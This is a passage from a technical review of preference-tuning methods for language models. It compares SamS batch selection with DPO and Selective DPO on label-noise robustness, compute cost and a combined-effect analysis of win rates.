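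They then flipped 20% of the training labels at random and repeated the runs. The accuracies, in per cent, are approximate.

| Dataset and method | Original labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, DPO | 64 | 58 |
| Anthropic-HH, SamS | 67 | 64 |
| SHP, DPO | 68 | 64 |
| SHP, SamS | 70 | 68 |

Flipping labels hurt SamS about half as much as it hurt DPO and doubled SamS's lead over DPO on both datasets. The margin term may explain this, because a model that has learned from mostly correct labels will tend to give a flipped pair a negative margin, which lowers the pair's reward. In the grid curriculum of Li and colleagues, by contrast, flipping a label leaves the pair in the same cell.

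The other term in the sample-level reward may work against this. After a flip, the worse response is labelled "chosen", and if the model also assigns that response a low probability, the pair's reward rises. Huang and colleagues report accuracy but not the share of flipped pairs that SamS selected, so the margin explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A batch of 64 contains about 13 flipped pairs on average, so even a scheduler that excluded all of them would have to drop about 19 correctly labelled pairs to keep only 32.

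The best share to keep is uncertain. In an ablation on Anthropic-HH with the original labels, the accuracies were as follows.

| Share of each batch kept | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 63 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 75% | 68 |
| 100% (ordinary DPO) | 64 |

Keeping a quarter was slightly worse than ordinary DPO, and 75% did slightly better than the 50% used in the main experiments.

### Time and memory

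Huang and colleagues report that SamS uses about 18% less GPU memory than DPO because it runs the backward pass, which computes the gradients, on only half of the batch. The runtime is almost the same: training Llama on eight A100 GPUs takes 2.4 hours with SamS and 2.3 with DPO.

Halving the backward pass saves no time with SamS, presumably because the scheduler's own computation uses up the saving. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, and the reference model adds another forward pass, SamS should save about a quarter of the language model's computation. The scheduler's exploitation network has 16 layers with a width of 4,096, or about 270 million weights if each layer is a full square matrix. That is small compared with Llama's eight billion, but not negligible.

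The encoder also needs training before DPO begins. When the language model has written its own responses, as in the UltraFeedback experiments, this requires running the frozen model over the preference data. If the 2.4 hours exclude this stage, SamS takes longer in total.

### SamS on the pairs that Selective DPO keeps

Huang and colleagues tested the combination on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the PairRM data. Selective DPO first removed the pairs with high validation loss, and SamS then chose pairs from each batch of the remaining data.

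| Method | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| SamS | 42.2 | 40.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Selective DPO | 41.7 | 40.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 + 1.2 |
| Selective DPO with SamS | 46.5 | 44.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 + 1.3 |

The six hours are for scoring the pairs. The paper's text and table give different runtimes, so the times are only a rough guide. On these figures, adding the filter to SamS raised the LC win rate by 4.3 points and tripled the total time.

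These are the four runs needed to measure a combined effect, with SamS taking the place of a curriculum. On LC win rate, Selective DPO alone gained 1.4 points over DPO and SamS alone gained 1.9, for a sum of 3.3. Together they gained 6.2 points. The combined effect is

46.5 − 41.7 − 42.2 + 40.3 = +2.9 points.

SamS added 1.9 points on the full dataset but 4.8 on the filtered one, so filtering and SamS seem to have helped each other. On raw win rate, however, their gains were close to additive. The separate gains were 3.0 and 2.6 points, and the joint gain was 6.1, only 0.5 more than their sum.

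Both win rates are based on the same answers, so the difference between +2.9 and +0.5 comes entirely from the correction for length. The LC win rate exceeded the raw one by 2.4 points for DPO, 1.7 for SamS and 0.8 for Selective DPO, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' observation that their filter tends to favour longer answers. When SamS and Selective DPO were combined, the gap was 2.5 points, about the same as for DPO. Adding SamS may therefore have undone the filter's effect on length, but confirming this would require the answers' average lengths.

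Neither estimate is precise. At these win rates, the standard error of the combined effect would be about 3.5 points if the four scores were independent. The shared prompts should reduce this, but +2.9 could still easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues say in the paper's checklist that they used ten random seeds, but they report no error bars. If each score is an average over ten training runs, variation between seeds adds little to the uncertainty, but the choice of prompts still contributes to it.

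The evidence against complete overlap is stronger. If SamS and the filter only removed the same bad pairs, using both should score about 42.2%, the same as the better of the two alone. The combined run scored 4.3 points higher than the better single method on LC win rate and 3.1 points higher on raw win rate.

### Why the combined effect is uncertain

SamS kept 50% of each batch when used alone but 75% when used on the filtered data, so the two rows of the test differ in the SamS setting as well as in the data. In the Pythia ablation, keeping 75% worked slightly better than 50%. If the same were true for Llama, SamS alone would have scored above 42.2% at 75%, and each extra point would lower the combined effect by a point.

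The share of pairs kept also affects how much the model loses by training on fewer of them. On the full dataset, keeping a random half of each batch lowered the LC win rate from 40.3% to 37.5%. The scheduler's choice of pairs therefore added 4.7 points over a random choice, but 2.8 of those points only made up for this loss. On the filtered dataset, SamS left out a quarter of each batch, so it probably had less to make up. The study didn't include a run on a random 75% of each filtered batch, which would have measured the loss. The table shows how the result depends on what that run would have scored.

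| Assumed LC win rate with a random 75% | Value of SamS's choice, filtered data | Value of SamS's choice, full data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7 (no loss) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 40.3 (loss of 1.4) | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 38.9 (loss of 2.8) | 7.6 | 4.7 | 2.9 |

If leaving out a random quarter of the data didn't lower performance, SamS's choices helped almost equally on both datasets, and the apparent combined effect came from the difference in how much data it kept. The full 2.9 points would remain only if leaving out a quarter lowered performance as much as leaving out half.

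The DPO score matters just as much, because the formula adds it and the combined effect therefore rises or falls with it point for point. If Huang and colleagues took the 40.3% from *SimPO*, and DPO would have scored two points lower in their own code, the combined effect would fall to 0.9. *AlphaDPO* reports 40.2% for DPO on the same model, which is some evidence that the figure is about right.

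Selective DPO also sorts the pairs it keeps from easy to hard, so the filtered row reflects both selection and order. Without a run on the same pairs in random order, the test can't separate the two effects. The earlier results of Gao and colleagues suggest that sorting the filtered pairs makes little difference to DPO alone, but it could matter more with SamS. If the combined run kept the sorted order, each batch would contain pairs with almost the same validation loss. The margin term would then differ less between pairs, and the probability of the chosen response would have more influence, whereas both terms would matter in shuffled batches.

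Filtering could plausibly reduce or increase the gain from scheduling. The margin term and the validation loss filter favour similar pairs, so their gains should overlap. But filtering removes many of the pairs with very negative margins, which otherwise dominate the batch-level reward, so the scheduler would get a clearer signal and might choose better. Measuring how accurately the scheduler predicts rewards on each dataset would test the second explanation.

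The result also comes from one model and one dataset. Selective DPO gained only 1.4 points of LC win rate in this test, compared with 6.7 for the base version of Llama in the study by Gao and colleagues. The PairRM data may explain some of the difference. It pairs the best and worst of five responses, which already favours large explicit margins, so it may contain fewer pairs that a filter should remove. SamS might add less where filtering helps more, and an experiment on the original UltraFeedback pairs could test this.

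Selective DPO's score of 41.7% is further evidence that the 3.25% Pang and colleagues reported for it on the same Llama model came from a failed run.

### Selection in online DPO

The later *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of choosing which responses to pair and label in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses during training. The runs share the same prompts, starting model and training budget, and differ only in the selection strategy and the judge that guides it. The title suggests that random choice is hard to beat in this setting.

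This does not contradict the gains from SamS over a random half, because an online method chooses among fresh responses from the current model, while SamS works with a fixed dataset that may contain old labelling errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also studies selection without varying the training order, so it isn't a second test of the combination. But it makes the missing random 75% run more important, since a random choice from data a filter has already cleaned could also be a strong baseline.
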